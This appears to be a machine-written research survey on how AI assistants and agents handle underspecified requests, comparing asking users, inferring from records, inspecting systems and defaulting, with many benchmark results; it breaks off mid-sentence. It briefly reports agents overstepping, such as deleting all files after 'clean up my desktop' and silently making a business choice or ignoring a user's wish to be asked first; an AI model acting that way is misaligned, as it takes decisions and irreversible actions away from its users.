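# Kinds of missing context in requests to AI assistants, and how each can be filled

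## Four kinds of missing context and four ways to fill them

People rarely tell an AI assistant everything that a good response depends on. Often this does no harm, because any reader would fill in the rest the same way. At other times the missing information changes what the right response is, and the assistant has to find it or go ahead without it. Wrong guesses matter more with agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. An agent that guesses wrong may have changed files or booked a flight before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot would only have written an unhelpful paragraph.

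Carelessness is only one reason people leave context out of requests. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) repeats an argument from linguistics that leaving things unsaid makes language efficient. One of its examples, "Don't spend too much", works well enough between people who roughly agree on how much is too much. Users may also not know what information the model lacks or what the task requires, as Li, Kim and Wang (2025) point out in *QuestBench*.

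Suppose a user types "Redo our sign-up page" to an agent that can read and change the company's code. The request lacks four pieces of context. The first is whether the user can edit code, which determines whether the agent should hand over a set of changes for review or a finished page. The second is what look the user likes, and the third is which framework and components the site uses. The fourth is what the new page is for. The user may want more sign-ups or fewer fake accounts, and these goals conflict because the usual way to get more sign-ups is to cut fields and steps, while keeping out fakes tends to mean adding some, such as an e-mail confirmation.

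Each of these is a gap, meaning information that a good response depends on but the request does not supply. A request is underspecified when at least one gap could change what the right response is. The gaps in the sign-up page example differ in who or what holds the answer.

Whether the user can edit code is a *user fact*, something true of the user or their current situation, like a medical condition, a budget or the number of guests at a dinner. The user knows it and can usually state it in a few words.

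The look the user likes is a matter of *taste*, meaning what a person prefers among results that all do the job. The user has this answer too, though they may not know it until they see a page. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for writing code, distinguishes a page that renders without errors from one that trained designers would call professional, and observes that an error-free page can look anything from poor to excellent. The user's taste then decides between pages that meet the designers' standard.

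The framework and the components are part of the *environment*, which means the files, systems, data, rules and other surroundings in which the result must work. This information is in the code, so no person has to know it, and a user from the marketing department may know less about it than the agent could learn in a minute.

Whether the user wants more sign-ups or fewer fakes is a question about the *goal*, what the user wants the result to achieve, including what counts as finished. The user knows the goal, or whoever gave them the job does. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, similarly distinguishes a person's immediate desires from their final goals. For example, someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work. The constitution also describes "background desiderata", unstated standards that the user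 might not mention even when asked about their goals. For example, a user probably does not want the code moved to another programming language. That standard may be the user's taste, or the environment may impose it because everything else on the site uses the same language.

### Asking, inferring, inspecting and defaulting

An assistant can fill a gap in four ways. One is *asking* the user a question, such as "Is the aim more sign-ups, or fewer fake accounts?" An assistant with several questions can put them all in one message or spread them over several turns. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well assistants remember the way a user likes to interact, treats these two options as separate preferences.

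*Inferring* means estimating the missing context from the request itself or from records of what the user has said and done. The word "our" suggests that the user works for the company. If they pasted in code last week and asked why it failed, they can probably edit code. If they have complained twice this month about spam accounts, the goal is probably fewer fake accounts. These estimates could be wrong, since the spam complaints, for example, could have come from a different worry.

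*Inspecting* is finding out by reading files, querying systems or running tests. The agent opens the code, lists the libraries it depends on and loads the current page in a browser. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why inspecting should be kept separate from asking. In its example, a traveller wants to move to a "later" flight. Only the traveller can explain what "later" means, but the airline's system holds the ticket number. An agent that asks the traveller for the number burdens them and stalls the task, while an agent that only consults the system books the wrong flight.

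*Defaulting* means proceeding on an assumption that suits most cases. The agent might keep the current fields and framework, restyle the page in a plain, modern style and assume that the company wants more sign-ups. Models often do this without being told to. According to *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026), when a prompt leaves something out, a model picks plausible defaults, which are often reasonable but are "the model's choices, not the user's". Developers partly want agents to do this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's published rules for model behaviour, says an agent should fill in details by itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

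An assistant that fills a gap with an assumption can state it or leave it unstated. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, with another language model playing the user. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often left them unstated. If a travel plan assumes a car without saying so, someone who relies on public transport may book a room before finding out. One response in the study doesn't fit neatly into any of the four ways. When asked how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without needing to know which one the child used. Covering several possibilities works for advice, but not for building a website that needs a single sign-up page.

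The boundaries between the four methods need some care, because the literature uses the terms loosely. *Why Bother Me Again?* uses "Infer" for an assistant that asks nothing and fills the missing fields with safe defaults, which this report calls defaulting. An inference relies on evidence about the particular user, whereas a default would be the same for anyone. Inspecting and inferring can both begin with opening a file. The agent is inspecting if the file contains the answer, as a list of libraries does, and inferring if the file only provides a clue, as when it reads the change history to judge whether the user can code.

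Each of the four ways can fill more than one kind of gap. The agent could ask about the goal of the sign-up page, infer it from the complaints about spam, find a ticket in the company's task tracker headed "Stop the bot accounts", or assume the most common goal. In *RealSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on realistic requests, the agent also has a choice when a bug report omits the behaviour the user wants. It may ask a targeted question or work out the answer from the request and the surrounding code.

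### Ambiguous requests and requests with something missing

"Redo" could mean giving the existing page a new look or building a new one from scratch. An ambiguous request like this has several readings, and an agent could carry out any of them in full. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives an example with worse consequences, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Other requests have only one reading but leave out information needed to carry them out.

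*QuestBench* has the cleanest account of the difference. Li and colleagues split the work of answering into two stages. The model first turns the words into a formal problem, with variables, constraints that relate them and a target to solve for. Then it solves the problem. Ambiguity arises in the first stage, when the words allow more than one formal problem. Underspecification, in their strict sense, arises in the second: the problem is clear, but the constraints and the known values together do not fix the target. Suppose Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. With *x*₀ for the eggs at the start, *x*₁ for the eggs eaten and *y* for the eggs left, the problem is

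*y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, with *x*₁ = 1.

The problem is unambiguous, but it can't be solved without *x*₀. No other missing value is needed to determine *y*, so the model should ask for *x*₀.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same apparatus to measure how much is missing. The measure, *k*, is the number of unknowns that a model must know jointly before every possible answer is settled. The egg problem has *k* = 1. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden animal can swim and may be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. Telling all four apart takes three more facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers), so *k* = 3, although a player who asks about gills first and hears "yes" already knows it is the shark.

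The strict definition suits equations better than requests for something like a sign-up page. An agent can always produce *some* page, whatever the user left out, so hardly any request of this sort is unsolvable. The looser test, whether the missing piece could change the right response, fits such work better. It also covers ambiguity, because which reading the user meant is then another missing piece. Published papers differ on whether to treat ambiguity and missing information together. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts questions with a missing component and questions with an ambiguous term as two types of underspecified question. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks for agents, adopts the strict distinction and sets ambiguity aside. Yet one of its own examples of missing information is "Send the report to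 the team", where it is unclear which team the user means.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most workable classification, in which each kind of gap has an ambiguous form and a missing form. One of its tasks shows both forms of a gap in the goal. The full request is to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the missing version names the file but requests nothing.

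Whether anything is missing also depends on the reader. *TestJack* (2026) argues that in coding tasks, an author leaves out what any reader should be able to infer, which is harmless as long as they share the same background. A designer who has worked at the company for five years might find "Redo our sign-up page" complete. A newly installed agent would need more context, though less if it had access to last month's meeting notes.

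### Borderline cases

A budget is a user fact when it is what the person can afford. It is a limit on the goal when the user's manager has allowed a fixed sum for the new page and overspending would count as failure. It is part of the environment when the company keeps its spending limits in a policy document. The place to look for the number differs in each case, even if the number is the same.

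House style can similarly move from one kind of missing context to another. A preference for rounded buttons and a particular blue starts as the taste of someone at a company. Once somebody writes it into a style guide or a file of colour settings, an agent can look it up without asking anyone. Much of what looks like taste in company work has probably been written down already, but a person designing a page for their own wedding has no such file. The kind of context that is missing therefore depends partly on what people have written down, and it can change even when the user still wants the same thing.

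### Three published classifications

Researchers have sorted missing information in other ways, usually to suit the tasks they were testing. Pu and Lee's team looked at which omissions made agents fail or diverge in 33 simulated office tasks, and settled on the categories goal, constraint, input and context. *AM-Bench* uses goal, context and constraint, where constraint mainly means permissions and access rules. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. It compared the first and last versions of questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent, and sorted the additions into scope, terminology and preference. The table shows roughly where the four kinds fall in each scheme.

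| Kind of gap | LHAW, Pu and colleagues | AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues | Underspec-DR, Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User fact | Constraint (a flight budget); context (who "the team" is) | No place of its own; context at best | Scope, where the place or population is the user's own |
| Taste | Constraint (a header colour); goal (a format) | No place of its own; goal at best | Preference, mixed with evaluation criteria and comparisons |
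| Environment | Input; context (house conventions) | Context; constraint (access rules) | Terminology, in part |
| Goal | Goal; constraint (what makes a customer "top") | Goal | Scope; preference (evaluation criteria) |

No scheme has a category for taste alone. "Preference" comes nearest, but it puts the layout of an answer together with the criteria the answer must apply, and a wrong criterion can make a report useless in a way that a wrong layout seldom does. In *LHAW* the method itself pushes taste aside. A language model scores each piece of information in a task for criticality (how badly a wrong value would hurt) and guessability (how easily an agent could recover it), and ranks the pieces by

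priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

Under the instructions, a purely cosmetic difference has a criticality of zero, so its priority is also zero, however hard it is to guess. A colour is included only if the original task required it, as with the sky-blue header in one spreadsheet exercise. User facts are included, but they are spread across constraint, context and scope. Results from the three benchmarks therefore apply fairly directly to goal and environment, only partly to user facts, and very little to taste.

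### Two claims about the four kinds

One claim is that the kind of gap should decide the remedy. The flight example from Li and colleagues supports a two-way version, in which the agent asks about what only the user knows and looks up the rest. Part of the claim is true by definition, since the answer to an environment gap lies in files and systems that an agent with access can read. The claim is more open to dispute for user facts, taste and goals, because the user holds all three and they may not need different remedies. The guessability score in *LHAW* suggests that the remedy should depend instead on the individual piece of information. Pu and colleagues score each piece separately, whatever its category, on a scale from values the user must supply, through values an agent could discover by listing some files, to obvious defaults. If that is the right level at which to decide, two gaps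 of the same kind may need different remedies, and the kind gives only a first guess at which remedy to use.

The other claim is that the most common kind of missing context differs by domain. Missing facts about the environment would presumably be most common in work on existing code, missing information about taste in visual design, and missing facts about the user in medical advice. If so, a developer could set an assistant's habits by domain, so that a coding agent inspects the environment before asking questions and a health assistant asks about the user before giving advice. Testing this claim requires counts of real requests sorted by who or what held the missing answer, but most published counts sort requests in other ways.

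## The case for asking the user

When a user's goals or circumstances have just changed, old records and defaults can't reflect the change, but the user can usually explain it in a sentence. Suppose the company with the sign-up page spent last year chasing new customers, and yesterday its finance team found that thousands of the new accounts were fake. Every plan and ticket the agent can read still calls for more sign-ups, but the person typing the request was in yesterday's meeting about the fake accounts and knows the goal has changed. Similarly, a traveller who always takes the cheapest flight may need to reach a funeral on time this week.

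A wrong guess also wastes more work the longer an agent acts on it. An agent that assumes the company wants more sign-ups may cut the form to two fields, rewrite the checks behind it, change the tests to match and shorten the welcome e-mail. If the aim was fewer fake accounts, most of that work is useless, and the user has to read through it to find out. One question at the start would have prevented this, but the same question helps less once half the page is built. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which covers long tasks for agents, describes diminishing returns from later and repeated questions.

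Asking also lets the people responsible for a decision make it. Whether to accept fewer sign-ups in order to block more fake accounts is a business choice, and an agent that silently makes it takes that choice away from the people who will have to answer for it. This is true even when the agent guesses right. The argument has little force when the missing context is about the environment, because the agent usually needs to find a fact rather than make a choice.

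People who want help with a question of their own often like being asked for more context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four Google Research studies in which 163 people brought their own health questions to an assistant. In one study, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that spent at least four turns asking questions before it answered to one that answered at once and asked questions afterwards. In the largest study, 130 people tried both an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained to ask questions. They found the version that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but in a direct comparison they had no clear favourite for ease, efficiency or future use. That version also showed the answer so far in a side column, so the higher ratings can't be attributed to the questions alone. The ratings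 also measure people's impressions of the conversations, and an assistant can seem well tailored while giving wrong information.

### What makes a question worth asking

A question is worth asking if the user can answer it, the answer would change the result, and the agent can't find the answer elsewhere. "Is the aim more sign-ups, or fewer fake accounts?" meets all three conditions. "How many people will use the new page?" fails the first, because nobody knows yet. "Which framework does the site use?" fails the third, because the agent can read the answer in the code.

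An assistant can easily ask a question whose answer makes no difference to its decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller has to arrive could settle the choice, but asking which airline they prefer would only reveal something about them that doesn't affect it.

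### Questions that helped a coding agent

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which questions help with real software problems. They started from 112 reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified while screening SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from issues in open-source projects. They sorted the missing information into six categories:

- error information, such as an error message or a description of the wrong output
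- expected behaviour, meaning what the program should do instead
- implementation details, such as which functions to change
- external references, such as the documentation of another library
- steps that reproduce the fault
- the software version and environment

GPT-5 then rewrote the 500 reports in SWE-Bench Verified, the subset that passed the experts' screening, removing up to three of these categories at a time. A coding agent that could not ask questions attempted 700 of the incomplete versions, and an attempt counted as a success if the agent's changes passed all the project's tests. The agent succeeded on 43.8% of tasks with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

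Vijayvargiya and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to estimate which omissions hurt success most. A statistical model predicts success from the categories of information present in a report. The method calculates how much adding each category changes the prediction, averaged over the possible combinations of the others. The average size of that change is the category's score. Error information scored highest, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour scored 0.057 and external references 0.036. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is only approximate. The researchers suggest that error messages help because they often point to a file or a line, which narrows the agent's search.

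Expected behaviour is the category closest to the goal, but its low score is weak evidence against asking about goals. A bug report often implies what the program should have done, whereas "Redo our sign-up page" implies very little about what the page is for. The paper also argues that people most often omit information that matters less, but this is doubtful because its text and table are inconsistent. The text lists expected behaviour as missing from 65% of the 112 reports and error information from 33%, while the table swaps the two figures.

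The next step was to see which questions a user could answer. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions about 500 incomplete reports. GPT-5 also judged the questions, counting one as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the incomplete one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for one small thing that the user could see, copy or do, such as the Python version or the stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash). Unanswerable questions asked about hidden internals, such as the order in which the program's layers run, or called for a judgement, such as which version would be best.

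Success levelled off and sometimes fell as the agent asked more questions, and a smaller share of those questions could be answered. The researchers' explanation is that each extra question adds less useful information and more irrelevant material, which stays in the agent's context while it works.

They used these findings to train Clariti, a small model that only writes questions. Its reward was

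reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance).

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the incomplete report doesn't already answer, and answerability is the share that the full report can answer. Diversity penalises generic or repetitive questions, and relevance gives more weight to categories with high Shapley scores. The final test used 250 incomplete reports. Before the agent started work on each one, a simulated user answered one round of its questions using the full report.

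| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Clariti, trained without the answerability term | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

With three questions per task, Clariti made up three quarters of the loss caused by missing information. It did about as well as GPT-5 while asking fewer questions, probably because its questions were better targeted. Of Clariti's questions, 26% were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Still, nearly two thirds of Clariti's questions produced no new information.

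Without the answerability term, Clariti did barely better than asking no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent solved 29.6% of the tasks with GPT-5 nano's questions, which were answerable about as often.

The experiment also didn't test whether the user was the only source for the answers, which is one condition for a good question. One of the paper's model questions asks the user to run the project's tests and share the output, but the coding agent had a command line and could have run many such tests itself. The results are good evidence that the missing information matters, but weaker evidence that the agent should get it from the user.

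### What asking costs

Questions interrupt people and take time. An agent with nothing else to work on stops until the user replies, so someone who starts it before lunch may come back to find a question and nothing done. In the small study by Sayres and colleagues, conversations took 4 to 16 turns with the assistant that asked questions first and 2 to 6 turns with the one that answered first. People can also miss the questions. When a later version of the assistant placed its questions inconsistently within long answers, only one of ten participants answered any directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical.

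An assistant might also lose the user's trust by asking about things it ought to know. The evidence is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on the quality of the question. *Why Bother Me Again?* reviews two studies of search engines that ask clarifying questions. Users were most satisfied when they had answered a useful question, but they rated a session with a poor question below one with no question.

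In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a drawback to asking that is harder to notice because it comes with higher satisfaction. They gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant's help, such as choosing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York or finding a flat. Each task had three fixed requirements and three open preferences. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half went straight to a recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a fixed requirement. For example, someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves might be recommended one that suited that choice but would arrive in two weeks, when the task required installation within one.

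The people who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no different from the other group's. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when a question had covered the faulty part of the plan (60%) than when it had not (43%).

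Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fit these people's preferences better. The two groups named the planted error at rates of 30% and 38%, which was not a significant difference. But the recommendation for the lock would still have missed its deadline. Zheng and colleagues' result complicates the argument that asking keeps the decision with the user, because people who have just made one choice seem to check the assistant's other choices less carefully. An assistant that asks about preferences therefore has more reason to check its own answer against the fixed requirements.

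### All at once, one at a time or not at all

People may also differ in whether they want an assistant to ask its questions all at once, one at a time or not at all. *Why Bother Me Again?* includes this among 14 preferences that an assistant has to learn from users' reactions in 99 sessions over four months of simulated life. A user can want different treatment at work and at home, and can change their mind after a bad experience. For example, someone whose assistant sent a message too soon might want it to check first from then on.

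Psychological research gives reasons to expect such differences. In one experiment that the paper reviews, students with a strong desire for a firm answer (a high "need for closure") asked for less information before judging a job candidate. The researchers expect such people to prefer one round of questions or none. In another study, people enjoyed a chat survey with one question per message more than a longer web form. However, the benchmark can't show how common each preference is, because its four users are language models playing characters based on two television sitcoms.

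In one of the health studies by Sayres and colleagues, six people preferred the assistant that sought context and three preferred the ordinary model. These three generally felt that their questions didn't need narrowing down. So how much an assistant should ask may depend on the request as much as on the person.

Assistants are poor at following users' preferences about whether and how to ask questions, even when they know them. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, the best memory system matched 59% of users' preferences, compared with 45% for random choice. Assistants told the right preference almost always selected it but did not always act on it. Those that were supposed to ask questions, either all at once or one at a time, mostly asked too few and acted on assumptions. A user who writes "ask me before you start" may therefore get a finished page without being asked anything.

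### When people cannot say what they need

So far the case for asking has assumed that the user has the answer, but librarians have had reasons to doubt this. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Robert Taylor reported that librarians he interviewed at specialist libraries said people seldom ask at first for what they want. One visitor asked for an address from a directory and turned out to need a search on moulds. Another's request to check whether a certain place existed became a search for information on rat repellents.

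Taylor explained this with four levels of need. A need begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to put into words (the visceral need). It becomes a rambling description in the person's mind (the conscious need), and then a clear statement of the question (the formalised need). Finally, the person recasts the question to suit what they think the library can deliver (the compromised need). The librarian hears only this last version and has to work back from it. "Redo our sign-up page" could also be a compromised need, if the user was worried about fake accounts and turned the worry into a job the agent could obviously do.

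Belkin, Oddy and Brooks took the objection further in *ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982). They argued that a search begins with an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which a person sees that they don't know enough to solve their problem but can't specify what they need to know, because that is the knowledge they lack. It is therefore unrealistic to ask them to specify it. The search systems of the time did roughly that, by treating a query as a description of the ideal document and looking for the closest match. Belkin's team judged this method suitable for only two of the 35 people they studied.

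The objection is strong against a question like "Can you give me more details?", which leaves the user to work out which details matter. But neither Taylor nor Belkin gave up on questions. Taylor observed that people who can't define what they want can often say why they need it, and most of the librarians he interviewed thought that finding out the purpose was critical. The librarians also asked about the subject, the person's background, leads that might help the search, and the kind of answer that would be acceptable. Sometimes a librarian paused to make a quick search and then asked whether the results were close, since a visitor who couldn't describe the right book might still recognise it.

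Belkin and colleagues designed a similar search system. The user would describe their problem in two or three paragraphs, without having to name the information that would solve it. The system would turn the description into a network of related ideas and choose a search method to suit it. It would then show the user a text, explain why it had chosen that text, and use the user's reaction to revise its representation of the problem.

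In both accounts, a good question helps the person form an answer they did not have when the conversation began. The evidence for this is modest. Taylor relied on librarians' descriptions of their own work and had no figures on how often it succeeded, and the 1982 paper described a design that its authors had not yet built. The Google health studies add some support from real users. One participant said that working out how much information to give was sometimes one of their main problems, and that the assistant's questions spared them that work.

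Asking works best when the missing context is the user's goal. "What made you want to change the page?" is easy to answer, and the user may well mention the fake accounts. It is safer to begin with an open question like this one, because a person with no settled goal may simply take one of the options offered. Asking whether the aim is more sign-ups or fewer fakes could also hide a third aim, such as making the page usable for blind customers. No question will help if the user is only passing on someone else's request. Taylor's librarians sometimes dealt with a researcher whom a vice president had sent and who did not know why, and they then had to find a tactful way to bring in the vice president.

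Users often know the missing fact about themselves but don't realise that it matters. Someone with a rash may know that they had chickenpox as a child but mention it only when the assistant asks. Asking can't supply a fact the user never knew, such as their blood pressure if nobody has measured it.

Asking the user won't fill most gaps about the environment. A marketing manager who doesn't know which framework the site uses can't work it out by talking with the agent, although they may know a colleague who can tell it. Questions can fill some gaps about taste, since seeing two layouts side by side can help a person discover which one they like, but some preferences can't be put into words.

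## The case for inferring from records and inspecting systems

Somebody has usually written down what a request leaves out, or left traces of it, and asking the user means they have to find it again and type it in. For example, an assistant that could read the site's code, the company's colour settings and last month's e-mails about spam might redo the sign-up page with hardly a question.

An agent can also gather more context by reading than by asking, because it can open fifty files in a few minutes but nobody will answer fifty questions. Records also contain things the user would never think to mention, such as a rule that every code change needs an entry in the project's list of changes. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) complain that assistants draw only on their own conversations with a user and have no access to everything else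 the person does at the computer.

### From activity to a profile to a guess

According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), most commercial assistants keep a simple record of short notes about the user, which they give the model at the start of every conversation. Shaikh and Horvitz's team built a general user model (GUM) that starts from a much wider record.

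The GUM takes in screenshots, e-mails and notifications. A filter first removes items the user would probably not expect the system to keep. A language model turns the rest into statements about the user, each with a written reason, a confidence score and a score for how fast it will go out of date. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the model might infer that the user has been invited (confidence 1.0) and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4).

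When new activity comes in, the system searches its older statements for related ones. It scores how well the words match, then discounts the score for age:

adjusted relevance = relevance × e^(−2 × α × age in days)

A larger α makes a statement fade faster. After one day, a statement keeps about 30% of its relevance with α = 0.6 and about 82% with α = 0.1. The model then revises the old statement based on the new one. For example, the system had recorded that the first author sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. When the author sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the model changed this to "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised its confidence from 6 to 10 out of 10.

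The same search supplies context for a request, so the request "Redo our sign-up page" should bring up the user's complaints about spam accounts. An assistant built on the GUM can also act without being asked. One found the paper's first author a place to rent a suit within budget.

Eighteen people each ran the system on their last 200 e-mails and judged a sample of the resulting statements. They rated 76% of them true, including every one with the highest confidence. Shaikh and colleagues describe the confidence scores as well calibrated, citing a Brier score of 0.17. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. But giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18. In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. The statements were true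 79% of the time, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement 50%. The confidence scores were mostly too low, which is safer than too high. Still, apart from the very highest scores, they are little help in deciding when an assistant should act on a guess and when it should ask.

In the five-person study, the more confident statements tended to be plain facts about the user, such as an employer or a research field. Statements about what people valued or felt drew mixed reactions even when they were true. The participants rated a quarter of the assistant's suggestions as strong or excellent. One was a plan for moving home that accounted for the person's roommate, budget and move-in date. All five participants knew the researchers directly or through a mutual acquaintance, so strangers might be harder to please.

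A true statement about a person is useful here only if it helps predict what they want now. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, using a month of phone use from 20 people. Their model, LongNAP, reads a person's last 16 actions and writes a first guess about what they are doing. It uses that guess to search its notes from earlier weeks, revises the guess based on what it finds, and predicts the next eight actions. For a researcher who has just opened some harsh reviews, the first guess might be that they will revise the paper. If the notes show that this person puts off writing and tends to delegate, the model would instead predict that they will message the co-authors to divide up the work.

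A language model compared LongNAP's predictions with what each person did next and rated about 17% of them as broad matches, rising to 26% among the most confident tenth. Predicting eight actions is much harder than choosing between two goals for a web page, so these figures probably understate how well inference could fill a single gap. Some people were also far easier to predict than others, such as one participant who used the phone almost entirely for online surveys.

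### What agents look up before acting

After listing the libraries the sign-up page uses, a coding agent would search the code for the form, read the files that use it, and run the existing tests to see what already works. It would change the code only after these steps, then run the tests again.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, recorded what four coding agents did on real tasks from open-source projects. In their new set of 138 tasks, the average project had 3,337 files, and the developers' solution changed two or three of them. Across the experiments, the agents reached at least one of the right files in 97% of attempts. On the new tasks, GPT-5.2 took about 12 steps (commands or file changes) per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 41. Few users would tolerate even a dozen questions about where things are.

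Office work is messier. Suppose a manager asks an agent to update the sales forecast for Thursday's meeting. The agent has to find the earlier forecasts, identify the current version, trace the spreadsheets that feed it, query the sales database for new figures, and check the last meeting's slides for the usual layout. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) tests this kind of search among thousands of linked files, and scores whether the agent found the right files and versions as well as whether the final document is good. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) uses smaller tests, but they still involve more files than a person would want to search by hand. One has about 697 government bulletins going back to 1939, and another has about 166 files of mixed types for each consulting, banking or legal task. An office agent also lacks the coding agent's best safeguard, because no test fails when a forecast is built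 on last month's spreadsheet.

Looking things up first can also show which questions are worth asking. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated customer service test in which the agent queried the shop's or airline's systems first. A second model then read each result and asked the user a question only if the result exposed a gap. This raised the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task on average. The users were language models, so the test didn't measure the patience of real customers, but it suggests that a few questions are still useful after the agent has looked things up.

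### Instruction files in a project

Code shows what a program does, but often not what its developers expect of new changes. New contributors learn that from colleagues who review their work. Many projects now write these expectations down in a text file, called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents can inspect. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active projects in October 2026. About 26% had at least one of these files, as did 60% of the 89 most popular.

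The typical set of instructions is about 800 words long. Rules about code conventions and about building the software each appear in nearly three quarters of the projects that have instructions. Half of these projects have a rule about checking work before declaring it finished, which settles part of the goal in advance. Language models sorted the statements by topic, and Zarzycki's own labels often differed from theirs, so these shares are rough. Some rules would be impossible to guess. For example, among files with rules about commit messages (the notes that accompany each change), 7.4% forbid crediting an AI tool and 3.5% require it.

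About three quarters of the instructions give no reason. An agent can obey a rule such as "Don't edit the welcome e-mail" without knowing the reason for it, but it can't tell whether the rule still applies when the user asks for a sign-up process that makes the e-mail inaccurate.

It is less clear that the files improve results. Gloaguen and colleagues ran their 138 tasks with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file written by a coding agent. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the agent-written files lowered it by 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both kinds of file made the agents do more work, and the agent-written ones raised costs by over 20%. The agents did follow the files' instructions. For example, they used the package installer uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned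 it and almost never otherwise. But the overviews of project folders that many files contain didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents lacked skill rather than information. For example, one agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. With only 17 tasks, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In one project, the file warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude ran the whole suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and finished sooner. The time saving is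 too uncertain to rely on by itself, but Khatri notes that *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) also found shorter running times.

These null results are weaker evidence about missing context than they appear. Gloaguen's team had a language model rewrite each task as a detailed description, with the expected behaviour and a specification, which supplied much of the context that a file might have added. Both studies also counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, and such tests don't check many of the instructions in the files.

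*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's change to Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates, that passed all 171 checks but lacked the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires. The paper's system, RepoNorm, searches a project for such norms before any task begins and gives the agent a list with the evidence for each. On 121 tasks with three models, the list improved compliance by 11% to 18% for norms that the request had left out. The share of tasks with working code also rose, but not significantly. In a checked sample of the norms RepoNorm found, about one in seven was wrong. Together, the studies suggest that written norms help an agent more with producing a change the project will accept than with writing code that runs.

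### Reading wants from surroundings

Surroundings can reveal what people want as well as the current state of things. Suppose Alice sends a robot to a purple door and a vase stands in the way. The robot takes the shortest path and breaks the vase, because nobody told it not to. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) realised that the robot could infer the missing instruction from the room. Alice has been walking around in it for some time and the vase is still whole, which would be surprising if she didn't care about it. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which somebody must have cared enough to build because it couldn't have formed on its own.

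Shah's team turned this into an algorithm that reasons backwards from the present state, *s*₀. For each possible set of wants, θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the past courses of action that could have led someone with those wants to *s*₀:

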